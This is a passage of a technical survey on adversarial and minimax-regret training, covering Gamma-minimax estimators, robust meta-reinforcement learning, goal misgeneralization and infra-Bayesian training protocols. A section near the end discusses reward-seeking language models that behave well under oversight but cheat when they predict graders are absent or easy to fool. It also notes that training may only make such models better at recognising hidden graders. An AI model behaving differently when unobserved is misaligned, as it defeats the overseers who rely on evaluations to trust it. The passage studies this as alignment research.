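If each search for the worst distribution can miss the true maximum by up to ε, an error of up to ε remains however long training lasts. That search is NP-hard in general. The theorem also does not cover the networks in the experiments, because a risk that is convex in the estimates is generally not convex in a network's weights. For nonconvex risks, Luedtke and colleagues prove convergence only to a local minimum.

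### Comparisons with standard estimators

The table gives the worst-case risks that Luedtke and colleagues found in several problems.

| Problem | Standard method | Its worst-case risk | Network's worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of a normal distribution, 50 observations | Maximum likelihood | 0.320 | 0.313 |
| Standard deviation of the same distribution | Maximum likelihood | 0.112 | 0.086 |
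| Regression coefficient, inputs with correlation 0.994 | Least squares | 11.6 | 8.9 |
| Regression coefficient, inputs with correlation 0.9 | Least squares | 0.171 | 0.184 |
| Sorting ten points into two clusters | Expectation-maximization | 9.6 | 1.3 |

The network's advantage in clustering is smaller when measured by the share of misclassified points, where the worst cases were 0.37 for the network and 0.39 for the standard method. The network was also about 400 times faster on each data set, after six hours of training. In another problem, the worst-case risk of maximum likelihood rose from about 1.5 to over 3.5 as the sample grew from 10 to 160, while the trained networks' risk fell.

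The network had a lower worst-case risk than maximum likelihood in 10 of 12 problems about predicting a yes-or-no outcome. If anything, the comparison favored maximum likelihood, because the researchers ran 300 searches for the distribution where the network did worst but only three for maximum likelihood, which was slow to compute.

The method constructed confidence regions poorly. Regions from a standard construction contained the true values 95% of the time for every distribution. Those from one version of the learned procedure contained them only 90% of the time in the worst case, even though they could be 27% larger.

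Nature's prior also often collapsed onto a single distribution, and the statistician then did poorly under all others. Penalising Nature whenever its prior was easier for the statistician than some fixed prior usually solved this. The penalty was not enough for yes-or-no prediction, where the researchers switched to a nested algorithm, or for drawing the edges of confidence regions, where they dropped the adversary and trained on a fixed, spread-out prior. The experiments took more than 10,000 GPU hours and covered only models with a limited number of parameters. On real data about Titanic passengers and an HIV vaccine trial, the learned procedures performed about as well as maximum likelihood.

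Strictly speaking, an alternating algorithm searches for a Gamma-minimax procedure rather than a minimax one, because Nature can choose only the priors that its network can represent. But this set of priors, Γ, results from the network's architecture and does not reflect any knowledge the statistician has.

### Learning to predict from a data set

Luedtke, Chung and Sofrygin (2020), in *Adversarial Monte Carlo Meta-Learning of Optimal Prediction Procedures*, extended the method to networks that learn from a data set how an outcome depends on several features. Each round of training has four steps:

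1. Nature's network turns random noise into a distribution P.
2. The program draws a data set from P, along with one further example.
3. The statistician's network reads the data set and predicts the outcome for the further example. Its loss is the squared difference from the true average outcome for those features.
4. The program adjusts the statistician to reduce the loss, then repeats the first three steps and adjusts Nature to increase it.

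Luedtke and colleagues proved that, if the set of priors Γ treats all orderings and units alike, some Gamma-minimax procedure ignores the order of the observations and features and the units of measurement. They therefore built these symmetries into the network. When they did not require the network to ignore the order of the observations, its error was four to seven times as large.

They also proved that an equilibrium exists under several conditions, one of which is that Γ is convex. The set of priors that a network can generate is usually not convex, and the set of policies that a network can represent often isn't either. Adding the missing mixtures to Γ would not change any procedure's worst-case average loss, because the loss under a mixture lies between the losses under its components. But Nature's equilibrium strategy may be one of those mixtures, and without it the two networks may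 have no equilibrium.

The next table shows errors in a regression problem with ten features, of which only one matters. Each test data set had 100 observations.

| Method | Coefficient always at its limit | Coefficient of any size up to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Lasso | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Network trained on 100 observations | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Network trained on 500 observations | 0.02 | 0.07 |

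The networks did very well when the coefficient was as large as the model allowed and less well otherwise. The lasso ranks first under a worst-case rule, which compares methods by their worse column. Luedtke and colleagues suspect that training reached a poor equilibrium, because the network trained on 500 observations beat the one trained on exactly the number of observations used in the test.

The networks did better in tests where up to five features mattered, matching or beating both standard methods when trained and tested on the same number of observations. In nonlinear problems where one feature mattered, a network trained on 100 observations had errors between 0.17 and 0.34, compared with 0.38 to 0.51 for a standard method that was not given the number of relevant features. On three real data sets, the individual networks performed inconsistently, but a combination of four of them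 ranked in the top two of eight methods on all three.

### A set of priors that expresses knowledge

Qiu and Luedtke (2020), in *Adversarial Meta-Learning of Gamma-Minimax Estimators That Leverage Prior Knowledge*, let the user state what is known and derive Γ from it. The set contains every prior π that meets a list of limits on averages:

$$\Gamma = \Big\{\pi : \mathbb{E}_{P\sim\pi}[\Phi_k(P)] \le c_k,\;\; k = 1,\dots,K\Big\}$$

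Each Φ measures some feature of the distribution P, and each c is the limit on its average.

The coin from the previous section shows what such a set does. For four flips with X heads, the minimax estimate of the probability of heads is (X + 1)/6, with an expected squared error of 0.028 for every coin. Now suppose the statistician knows that the coins from a certain mint are fair on average and that their biases have a standard deviation of at most 0.1, but knows nothing else about how the biases are distributed. The Gamma-minimax estimate is then

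$$\hat p = \frac{X+12}{28}$$

Its worst-case average error is 0.0086, less than a third as large. After four heads it gives 0.57, whereas the minimax estimate is 0.83. However, the guarantee covers only averages over the mint's coins. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the expected squared error is 0.118, more than four times the minimax estimate's.

The set Γ serves as a credal set. A prior over coins, together with the flip probabilities for each coin, gives one distribution over everything the statistician is unsure of, so a set of priors gives a set of such distributions. This set is convex, because a mixture of two priors that satisfy a limit on an average also satisfies it, and it is closed if the features Φ are bounded and continuous. Minimising the worst-case average loss over Γ is the same as maximising the lower expectation of minus the loss, which is maximin expected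 value over a credal set. Training fixes the whole procedure before any data arrive, so the estimator does not depart from it by updating each prior separately.

The worst prior is found more exactly here than in the alternating algorithm. Qiu and Luedtke begin with a finite list of possible distributions. A linear program finds the allowed prior on this list under which the estimator does worst, and a gradient step then reduces the estimator's average error under that prior. Once this settles, a random search adds distributions that fit the stated knowledge and on which the estimator does badly. If the estimator were exactly optimal for each list, the results would approach a Gamma-minimax estimator as the lists became finer, but gradient training guarantees only that the estimator comes close to a local minimum. Qiu and Luedtke also prove convergence for fictitious play, in which each player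 responds optimally to the mixture of the opponent's past choices, but this requires a full optimisation at every step.

Their main test is a problem from biodiversity research. An observer has recorded 100 individuals from a population with 188 categories and must predict how many new categories would appear among 200 more. The true expected number is 48. The stated knowledge is a range for the prior mean of this number and an interval that contains the number with at least 95% probability.

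| Stated knowledge: range for the mean; 95% interval | Network's squared error on the true population | Network's average error under the worst prior found | Best existing estimator under that prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45–50; 40–55 | 22 | 36 | 179 |
| 40–55; 30–65 | 56 | 85 | 142 |
| 35–60; 20–75 | 76 | 108 | 119 |

The best existing estimator had an error of 146 on the true population. The network received this estimator and a weaker one as inputs, and began training by outputting their average. The network's advantage under the worst prior nearly disappeared when the knowledge was vague. All the stated ranges contained the true value, so the experiment shows how much correct knowledge helps but doesn't test how much mistaken knowledge would hurt. The improvement was modest for estimating the population's entropy, where a good estimator already existed, and with almost no knowledge the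 network did slightly worse on the true population.

### Learning what to do when models disagree

For agents that act, knowledge about the probabilities is harder to write down as a list of limits. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) instead changed the experience a meta-trained agent receives, so that it would treat unfamiliar situations differently from ordinary gambles. They call Knightian uncertainty "ambiguity".

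In their urn experiments, the agent chooses between two urns of ten marbles and receives a reward that depends on the colour it draws. Green marbles are worth 1, red ones −1 and white ones 0. One urn holds marbles of a single colour and the other a random mix. In the simplest version the agent sees the contents of both urns and chooses once. Training and testing go as follows:

1. The researchers train 20 recurrent networks separately on urns with green, red and white marbles. Each learns to estimate the value of each choice, and their estimates end up nearly the same.
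2. They freeze these 20 networks and train another one, the top-policy. It never sees the marbles, only the mean and standard deviation of the 20 estimates for each choice. Its training also includes blue marbles, which are new to the 20 networks and make their estimates differ.
3. They test the whole system on urns with yellow marbles, which no part of it has met before. The alternative is always an urn of white marbles.

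The 20 estimates disagreed more when an urn held more yellow marbles. As the number of yellow marbles rose, agents trained with blue marbles worth −1 chose the white urn more often, while agents trained with a positive reward for blue marbles chose the urn with yellow marbles more often. The agents showed the same tendencies when they could not see inside the urns and had to learn about them over 20 draws. In that setting, all agents began with the single-colour urn, where one draw reveals the contents.

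A further experiment placed 20 marbles in a room. The agent could see two tiles in each direction and had 80 steps to collect marbles. Agents that had learned to avoid blue marbles picked up fewer of the unfamiliar grey ones. They also collected slightly fewer green ones, since avoiding both red and grey marbles made it harder to move around.

Grau-Moya and colleagues model ambiguity aversion as maximin over a set of priors, but their training procedure does not minimise over priors. The top-policy maximises its expected return after training in which disagreement among the 20 networks was usually followed by a loss or, under different rewards, a gain. Its caution is therefore a learned response to disagreement. This response carries over to yellow marbles because the top-policy cannot tell yellow from blue. The training protocol provides the 20 networks, hides the marbles, and sets the rewards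 that make unfamiliar things good or bad. The agent learns how strongly to react to disagreement.

The caution is therefore only as reliable as the signal. If all 20 networks made the same mistake about a new object, the signal would do little to make the top-policy cautious. The experiments also did not swap the rewards of two colours, which is the comparison that makes Ellsberg's urns informative. Without it, the results do not rule out an agent that just assigns yellow marbles a low expected reward.

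### An environment that anticipates the agent

The same study contains a procedure with a real adversary, designed to make agents sensitive to risk. Here the agent knows the probabilities but also cares how widely the rewards vary. During training, the environment changes the probability of each outcome o according to the agent's own estimate V of that outcome's value:

$$\rho(o\mid a) \propto T(o\mid a)\,e^{\beta V(o)}$$

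T is the true probability of the outcome after action a. If β is negative, outcomes the agent values highly become rarer. Grau-Moya and colleagues show that when β is small, the agent's value for an action is approximately the mean of V plus β times the variance of V.

With β = −1, the training environment draws red about 88% of the time from an urn with five green and five red marbles, so the agent learns to value that urn at −0.76, although its true average value is 0. It then prefers the white urn, even when the test draws are fair. In the experiments, agents trained with β = −1 chose the white urn most of the time, those trained with β = 0 were nearly neutral, and those trained with a positive β sought risk. The researchers tested five agents for each setting on all 66 possible mixtures of the three colours.

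An adversary would also choose these altered probabilities if it were trying to lower the agent's value while being penalized for KL divergence from the true probabilities. An agent trained on them therefore hedges against distributions close to the true one, but it does not represent those distributions as alternatives, having only learned from a world where bad outcomes are more likely than in reality.

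### Preparing for a shift in the tasks

Meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to adapt quickly to new tasks, had worst-case objectives by 2018, when *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning* defined the best learning procedure as the one with the lowest regret under the worst possible distribution of rewards. *Model-based Adversarial Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) introduced an algorithm for a related goal, which alternates between learning a model of how the environment behaves on one task and finding the task where the resulting policy falls furthest short of the optimum. The algorithm hedges against every task in a family, however unlikely.

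Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, restricted the adversary to distributions near the one used in training:

$$\min_\pi \max_{q}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}[\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,\theta)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad D(p,q)\le\varepsilon$$

Here p is the training distribution over tasks θ, q is the adversary's distribution, and D measures how far apart they are. With ε = 0 this is ordinary meta-training. As ε grows, it approaches minimax regret over all tasks.

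Ajay and colleagues' simplified analysis shows why the choice of ε matters. An agent explores at random until it finds a hidden goal, then returns to it in every later episode. If its exploration reaches goal g with probability d(g) per episode, finding the goal takes 1/d(g) episodes on average. The best exploration makes d(g) proportional to the square root of the goal's probability. Suppose there are 100 goals, and ten of them make up 99% of the training tasks. The table compares two ways of exploring when the tasks stay the same and when 20% of the probability moves to the other 90 goals.

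| Exploration optimised for | Episodes to find the goal, no shift | Episodes to find the goal, 20% shift |
|---|---|---|
| The training distribution | 17 | 92 |
| A shift of up to 20% | 27 | 51 |

Hedging here means exploring more widely, and it costs ten extra episodes if nothing changes.

Since the size of the shift isn't known in advance, the algorithm, DiAMetR, trains a recurrent network for each of several values of ε. It begins with ordinary meta-training and uses the recorded experience to learn a generative model of tasks. For each larger ε, it then alternates between training a new network on tasks from an adversarial distribution and changing that distribution to make the network do worse, with a penalty to keep the distribution within the limit. After training, a bandit algorithm uses Thompson sampling to choose a network for each successive task and gradually settles on the one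 that does best.

The objective is worst-case regret, but this algorithm updates the adversary to lower the network's return rather than to raise its regret. These two goals agree if the best achievable return is the same in every task, as do maximin and minimax regret. Otherwise the adversary may shift weight toward tasks where even the best policy gets a low return, although the limit on the shift restricts this.

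Ajay and colleagues report better performance on simulated robotics problems under a wide range of shifts. The selection step assumes that the new distribution stays fixed while the agent tries out its networks. It can't protect an agent that has to get its first task right.

The more recent *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also adjusts ε. It does so during training, arguing that a fixed ε can make training unstable or the policy too conservative.

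### Training on the hardest tasks

A simpler approach keeps the original task distribution and gives more weight to the tasks where the network currently does worst. *Fast and Robust* (2025) sets out the usual objectives, including CVaR, the average over a fixed share of tasks, those with the worst results. Rutherford and colleagues used CVaR to evaluate policies in environment design.

CVaR, a statistic about hard tasks, is also a worst case over a set of priors. Averaging over the worst 5% of tasks gives the same number as letting an adversary reweight the tasks, provided that it makes no task more than 20 times as probable as before. With 1,000 equally likely tasks, the adversary would give all the probability to the worst 50. So anyone who trains on CVaR has chosen a credal set, perhaps without intending to.

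*Distributionally robust minimization in meta-learning for system identification* (Rufolo, Piga and Forgione, 2025) applies a similar idea to networks that infer how a physical system behaves from its inputs and outputs. Prioritizing high-loss systems made the network more robust on both systems like those in training and unfamiliar ones. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (2026) uses task weighting for agents that learn many tasks at once.

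Finding the hard tasks takes the most work, because the agent has to attempt each candidate task before anyone knows its loss. *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (2025) trains a model to predict the loss instead. On a simulated running robot with varying body masses, this raised returns on the worst 5% of tasks by over 9% compared with ordinary meta-training. Average returns were about 10% higher than those of RoML, an earlier robust method that gives up some average performance for a better worst case.

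### Recurrent policies and exact worst cases

All these methods estimate the worst case by sampling, so nobody knows how much worse the true worst case is. Research on robust partially observable decision processes offers firmer guarantees for small problems. A robust process gives a set of possible values, rather than an exact value, for some of its probabilities. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024) points out that a good policy for such a process needs both memory and pessimism.

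The paper uses recurrent networks to obtain finite-state controllers. A finite-state controller has a fixed number of memory states, each with its own rule for choosing actions, and every observation moves it from one memory state to another. This memory is much more limited than a network's activations, but it allows dynamic programming to find the exact probabilities, within the allowed sets, under which a given controller does worst. These probabilities show where to improve the controller, and its return under them is a guaranteed minimum.

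*Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) considers an agent that faces one of a finite list of processes without knowing which. The method evaluates a finite-state controller on the whole list, then uses gradient steps to improve it on the process where it does worst. Because the hidden process stays the same, the controller can use its memory to identify the process. The guarantee covers only the listed processes. Both papers maximise the worst return rather than minimise regret.

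### Where the caution comes from

The designs differ in who finds the worst case and in what is left in the network afterwards.

| Design | What training hedges against | What finds the worst case | What the trained system contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Monte Carlo meta-learning | Any distribution in a model | A search or a second network | One procedure |
| Gamma-minimax estimators | Priors that fit stated knowledge | A linear program | One procedure |
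| Top-policy with 20 networks | No explicit set | Nothing | A response to disagreement |
| Environment that anticipates the agent | Distributions near the true one | The altered environment | Pessimistic values |
| DiAMetR | Task distributions within several distances | An adversarial task model | One policy per distance, and a bandit rule |
| Finite-state controllers | Stated sets of models | Exact evaluation | One controller |

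In most of these designs, something outside the network imposes the worst-case rule, and the network learns only the behaviour that the rule recommends for one set of priors. A Gamma-minimax network trained for coins with a standard deviation of at most 0.1 cannot produce the estimate for 0.2 without further training. Ajay and colleagues' system can adjust its level of caution, but a separately programmed bandit algorithm chooses the level, based on how well each network has done so far. Grau-Moya and colleagues' top-policy comes closest to learning when to be cautious, although it learned to react to disagreement rather than to apply a worst-case rule.

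A network could learn more of the rule if training varied the set and gave the network a description of it. Ajay and colleagues mention an earlier method of this kind, which conditions the policy on the uncertainty set. To do well on sets that were not used in training, such a network would have to learn how the best hedge depends on the set.

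## Does minimax-regret training prevent a policy from learning the wrong goal?

The failures discussed so far mostly involved policies that could not solve a level or that hedged badly, but a policy can also fail by competently doing the wrong thing. Suppose a mouse trains in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" then earn almost the same reward. If the mouse learns the second rule and someone moves the cheese, it still runs to the corner. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a policy stays capable in new situations but pursues a proxy goal that required nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal during training.

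In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed policies learning the wrong goal in modified video games. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses the mouse to study whether the choice of training objective can prevent this. "Goal" here describes only behaviour, so a mouse that acts like a corner-seeker has the wrong goal, whatever its network represents.

### Levels that separate the goals

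The paper treats the true goal and the proxy goal as two reward functions for the same mazes. In some levels, such as mazes with the cheese in the corner, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, so these levels cannot separate the two. In a separating level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns a true return more than a constant C below the best possible.

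Let α be the share of separating levels in training and β their share in use. Goal misgeneralization is most likely when α is close to 0, and it does the most damage when β is close to 1.

### Why a high average return is not enough

The first theorem covers training on a fixed distribution, with returns between 0 and 1. Suppose training stops at a policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, this policy may pursue the proxy goal in every level and, when deployed, fall short of the best true return by more than βC.

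The proof constructs such a policy. It follows the proxy goal perfectly in every level, and in separating levels it does so in a way that loses more than C. It loses at most 1 in each separating level and nothing in the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. For example, suppose 1% of the training mazes have the cheese outside the corner, and in those mazes the best policy averages 0.8 and the corner-seeking mouse gets 0. The mouse's average loss in training is 0.008, which is within a tolerance of 0.01. If the cheese is never in the corner after deployment, its average loss is 0.8.

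The theorem shows that such a policy would pass, but not that training will find it. More precise training could also rule it out. A policy that loses more than C in every separating level loses more than αC on average, so it fails if the tolerance is αC or less. But if α is 0.0001 and C is 0.5, training would have to come within 0.00005 of the best average return to rule the policy out this way.

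### Why low worst-case regret is enough

According to the second theorem, if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its average true return is within ε of the best possible under any distribution of levels. The proof assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in. Some policy can then do as well as possible in every level, so the minimum worst-case regret is 0, and a policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in each level. Its average regret is therefore also at most ε, however often each level occurs. If ε is less than 0.8, this rules out the corner-seeking mouse, which has a regret of 0.8 or more in some mazes.

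The converse also holds. Suppose a policy comes within ε of the best return under every distribution over these levels. Some of those distributions contain only one level, so the policy's regret is at most ε on each level. Protection against every possible shift among these levels therefore requires a near-minimax-regret policy, whatever method produces it.

The proof of the second theorem does not involve the proxy goal, and most of the difficulty lies in meeting the theorem's premise. In the first theorem ε limits the average loss, but in the second it limits the worst loss, which is a much stricter requirement. The two results therefore do not show that the same amount of training gives more protection under minimax regret. Minimax regret does strengthen the incentive to correct the mistake. An adversary that trains the corner-seeking mouse only on separating mazes raises its average loss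 from 0.008 to 0.8.

Maximin offers no such guarantee. If even one maze has no path to the cheese, maximin ranks a mouse that always finds reachable cheese no higher than one that seeks the corner.

The minimax-regret guarantee also weakens when the agent cannot observe which level it is in. If the agent cannot reduce its regret on T-mazes below some value of at least 0.8, a mouse with a regret of 0.8 in cheese mazes can still be a minimax-regret policy. The paper suggests a fix similar to the one in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*.

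### The grid-world experiments

The experiments used three grid worlds, each with its own proxy goal. The last column of the table gives the approximate share of separating levels that domain randomization needed to produce the intended behaviour.

| World | True goal | Proxy goal | Separating levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese elsewhere | 10% |
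| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests, using keys | Collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests | 10% |

Ordinary levels of Keys and Chests have 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key is worth collecting. In a level with 10 keys and 3 chests, a mouse that still goes after every key wastes time.

The agents saw the whole maze, which satisfies the theorem's assumption about observing the level. They had no recurrent memory, so the experiments did not test agents that adapt through memory.

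The researchers varied the share of separating levels from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 as baselines, and tested the trained agents on 256 separating levels. They compared domain randomization with robust PLR, which replays high-regret levels, and ACCEL, which also edits them. ACCEL's edits could create more separating levels from existing ones but could not turn an ordinary level into a separating one. The researchers ran both regret-based methods with an estimated and an exact measure of regret. The estimated measure subtracts the agent's current average return on a level from the highest return so far on that level. The exact measure uses a graph search to find the best possible return.

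When separating levels were too rare, agents trained with domain randomization earned low returns on them under the true goal but high returns under the proxy goal. They also did well on ordinary levels, so they had learned to navigate but pursued the wrong goal. Training for much longer helped slightly in Cheese on a Dish.

Regret-based training usually needed far fewer separating levels. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method succeeded when these levels made up 1% of the training distribution, and some succeeded with fewer. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three worlds at every nonzero proportion of separating levels tested, down to one in 100,000. Robust PLR with estimated regret was the least robust of the regret-based methods.

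Agents learned the wrong goal to varying degrees. The researchers tested one agent from each training configuration with the cheese in 122 different positions in the same maze. Agents found the cheese in more of these positions as the training method became more advanced or separating levels became more common.

In almost every case, the adversary chose separating levels more often than they occurred in the underlying distribution, as the theory predicts. The exception was estimated regret in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse than domain randomization. The estimate depends on the student's best return so far on a level, and a student that keeps chasing keys rarely gets a high return when chests are scarce. Suppose the student averages 0.2 on a separating level, where its best return is 0.3 and the highest possible return is 0.9. Its estimated regret is 0.1, but its true regret is 0.7.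 An ordinary level with an average of 0.6 and a best return of 0.8 has an estimated regret of 0.2, so it replaces the separating level in the buffer.

This error seems to have hurt ACCEL more than PLR because ACCEL also makes new versions of the levels it wrongly prioritizes. This qualifies one of the paper's more hopeful arguments, that more capable AI systems will also be better at finding the rare situations where a policy goes wrong, because a stronger search helps only if the regret estimate is good enough.

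### Which levels the adversary can reach

The developer doesn't have to know what the proxy goal is or which levels separate it from the true one, but the adversary must be able to find such levels. If their share is exactly 0, PLR has none to replay. In further experiments, ACCEL still prevented goal misgeneralization in this case when its edits could create separating levels.

The choice of editing operations can therefore decide whether the method works. A developer who never thought of moving the cheese might also leave its position out of the free parameters, and then the guarantee would not cover mazes with the cheese elsewhere. If no separating level is available before deployment, the paper suggests other approaches, such as an agent that asks an expert for help in unfamiliar situations.

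### When the reward is wrong

The reward must also be correct in the separating levels, which are unusual by definition. Suppose a developer learns the reward function from examples in which the cheese is always in the corner, and the learned function rewards reaching the corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse that goes to the cheese has high regret under this reward, while one that goes to the corner has none. Minimax-regret training would then teach the wrong goal very reliably, because the second theorem applies to whatever reward the training uses.

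A reward model that is accurate only on average does not remove this risk. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a learned reward can have a low error on its training data and still lead to a policy with large regret, mainly because the policy moves away from the situations in those data as it improves. An adversary in environment design adds a second shift by changing the levels, and it may well favour levels where an error in the reward makes the student's regret look high.

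### Which goal a policy learns

Neither theorem predicts which goal a policy will learn when several fit the training levels. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with agents that learned to reach one object, such as a red cross, in small mazes. This training doesn't determine whether the agent should prefer red things or crosses. Some agents then had a second stage of training with another object. The researchers tested 108 such agents on 276 pairs of objects, running each pair 100 times.

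The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. The agents also kept preferences from the first stage after the second, even for features that the new goal did not have. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more, and the new goal's other feature less, than they otherwise would have.

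These experiments had no adversary, but they suggest that timing matters in environment design. If an adversary starts to move the cheese only after the mouse has learned to seek the corner, some preference for corners may remain. Low worst-case regret would limit how much reward the mouse loses to this preference in levels the adversary can use, but the preference could still affect its behaviour in other levels.

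### Varied training and reward-seeking

Regret-based training trains a policy on the levels where a narrow rule fails. Recent work on language models raises the possibility that varied training encourages a different unwanted strategy, seeking reward itself. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward-hacking, where a model gets a high reward through actions its designers did not intend. A reward-seeking model works out what will be rewarded and acts on that. It may decline to cheat on a programming test only because it expects a grader to notice. Meinke argues that such a model behaves well under oversight but badly when it predicts that graders are absent or easy to fool.

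Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Arguments about such changes have so far been mostly qualitative, and the framework is meant to make them testable.

One such argument is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. *Physics of RL* proposes this as a hypothesis and supports it with a toy model. Suppose a language model reasons about reward with probability p. In environment i, its expected return is then

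$$J_i = p\,s_i + (1-p)\,l_i$$

where s is its return when it reasons about reward and l its return when it relies on skills specific to that environment. Training raises p wherever s is larger than l. If the habit of reasoning about reward carries over between environments, each of them adds to the same habit, while the local skills improve only with practice in their own environment. With enough environments, p can become large before the local skills catch up. The rarer the habit is at the start, the more environments this takes. The conclusion depends on the assumption that reasoning about reward transfers better than local skills, and that it pays off at the start.

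Some evidence suggests that selection of this general kind is predictable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning, and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives, to forecast how it will spread during training. With one learning constant, its equation predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common under different reward functions. But this does not test whether variety favours reward-seeking.

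Reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seekers either. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that a model sided more with its grader as training went on. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect.

None of this affects the mouse, whose network has no concept of a grader, but it matters for regret-based training of language models. The minimax-regret guarantee does not protect against a competent reward-seeker, because such a model gets the highest measured return in every training level and so has zero regret. If we treat "obtain the training reward" as a proxy goal, the adversary has no separating levels to find, because the same reward determines both the proxy return and the measured regret. A reward-seeker would behave differently from a model with the intended goal only where the reward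 is wrong or absent, and the theorem does not cover those cases.

An adversary could still catch a reward-seeker that misjudges when it is being graded. For example, the adversary might find a graded task that looks unsupervised, where the model cheats and loses reward. Training on this task can lower the model's regret by teaching it the intended goal, or just by making it better at recognising hidden graders.

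It is less clear whether regret-based training makes reward-seeking more likely than ordinary training does. An adversary that keeps returning to a few high-regret levels reduces the variety of training tasks, while one that generates new tasks increases it. Either way, regret-based training penalises rules like "go to the corner" that fail on some tasks, but not reward-seeking or the intended goal, which both succeed on all of them. An experiment could test this by training copies of one language model on tasks selected by regret or at random, then comparing their behaviour when the context indicates that they are not being graded.

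## Could a trained network carry infra-Bayesian structure without computing it?

An infra-Bayesian agent performs two compute-intensive calculations while it acts. It searches each credal set for the distribution under which its plan does worst, and after every observation it updates a set of affine measures, whose offsets record value from branches that the observation has ruled out. A network trained against an adversary performs neither calculation, but it could still make the same choices, because both calculations help the agent carry out a plan that it could have chosen before the episode began.

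### A plan made in advance needs no update

In the urn used earlier to explain the update, one third of the balls are red, an unknown share q between 0 and 2/3 are black, and the rest are yellow. A yellow ball wins 1 at once; otherwise the agent bets on red or black. Suppose an adversary chooses q in every training episode to lower the network's average winnings. Betting black guarantees an average of 2/3, while betting red guarantees only 1/3, so training leads the network to bet black without ever computing an offset. An agent that updates each distribution separately wrongly bets red.

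The same holds in general. Let f be the return of a plan on histories that agree with an observation, and g its return on all other histories. Before the observation, an affine measure with distribution μ, scale λ and offset b gives the whole plan the value

$$\lambda\mu\big(Lf+(1-L)g\big)+b \;=\; \lambda\mu(Lf)+\Big[\,b+\lambda\mu\big((1-L)g\big)\Big]$$

where L is 1 on histories that agree with the observation and 0 elsewhere. The right-hand side is the value of f under the updated affine measure, with the new offset in square brackets. The update has only regrouped the terms. If some other continuation had a higher worst-case value after the update, putting it into the plan would have raised the plan's worst-case value beforehand, so the plan was not optimal. A policy that maximises worst-case return over whole episodes therefore already acts, after every history, as the updating agent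 would.

Training also avoids the difficulty adamShimi raised about calculating returns in histories that did not happen. A network plays those histories in other episodes, so their returns still affect its weights.

The argument is about optimal policies, and real training stops short of the optimum. Suppose a certain history has probability 0.001 under the worst distribution. A mistake that reduces the payoff by 0.5 in that history lowers the plan's value by only 0.0005, and training may never correct it. An agent that recalculated when it reached that history would avoid the mistake.

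### A two-layer training protocol

The urn involves a single credal set, but an infra-Bayesian agent also has an ordinary prior over hypotheses, each with its own credal set. A matching training protocol would repeat these steps:

1. Draw a hypothesis h from the prior ζ.
2. Let an adversary, which knows h, choose a distribution μ from that hypothesis's credal set.
3. Let a network with memory play an episode in an environment drawn from μ, without telling it h or μ.
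4. Adjust the network to raise its return and the adversary to lower it.

The adversary can respond differently to each hypothesis but cannot change how often each one comes up. Its choices under different hypotheses do not constrain one another, so the minimum of the sum is the sum of the minima, and the ideal network solves

$$\max_\pi \sum_h \zeta(h)\,\min_{\mu\in h}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}[U]$$

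This is the infra-Bayesian objective for a whole episode. If every hypothesis contains a single distribution, the adversary has nothing to choose and the protocol is ordinary memory-based meta-learning. If there is only one hypothesis, the protocol is Gamma-minimax training, the kind Qiu and Luedtke ran for statistical estimators. The protocol follows from the definitions, and no published experiment appears to have combined the two layers.

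The prior makes learning worthwhile for the agent. Suppose an agent has 100 pulls of two arms, and each arm has a fixed probability of giving a reward of 1. A broad hypothesis, with prior probability 0.9, puts arm 1's probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and arm 2's between 0.4 and 0.8. An exact hypothesis, with prior probability 0.1, puts arm 1's at 0.7 and arm 2's at 0.4. The table compares the expected total rewards of two policies.

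| Policy | Worst case, broad hypothesis | Exact hypothesis | Weighted by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pull arm 2 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Pull arm 1 ten times and keep it if it pays at least six times, otherwise switch to arm 2 | 38.6 | 65.9 | 41.3 |

The two-layer objective favours trying arm 1. If the adversary could also choose the hypothesis, only the worst case would count, and the network would learn never to try arm 1.

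### Regret and return in the interval bandit

Environment design usually trains on regret, which leads to different behaviour from maximin even in very small problems. Aryal and colleagues' interval bandit has the same ranges as the broad hypothesis above, but new probabilities at every step. In this bandit, maximin always pulls arm 2.

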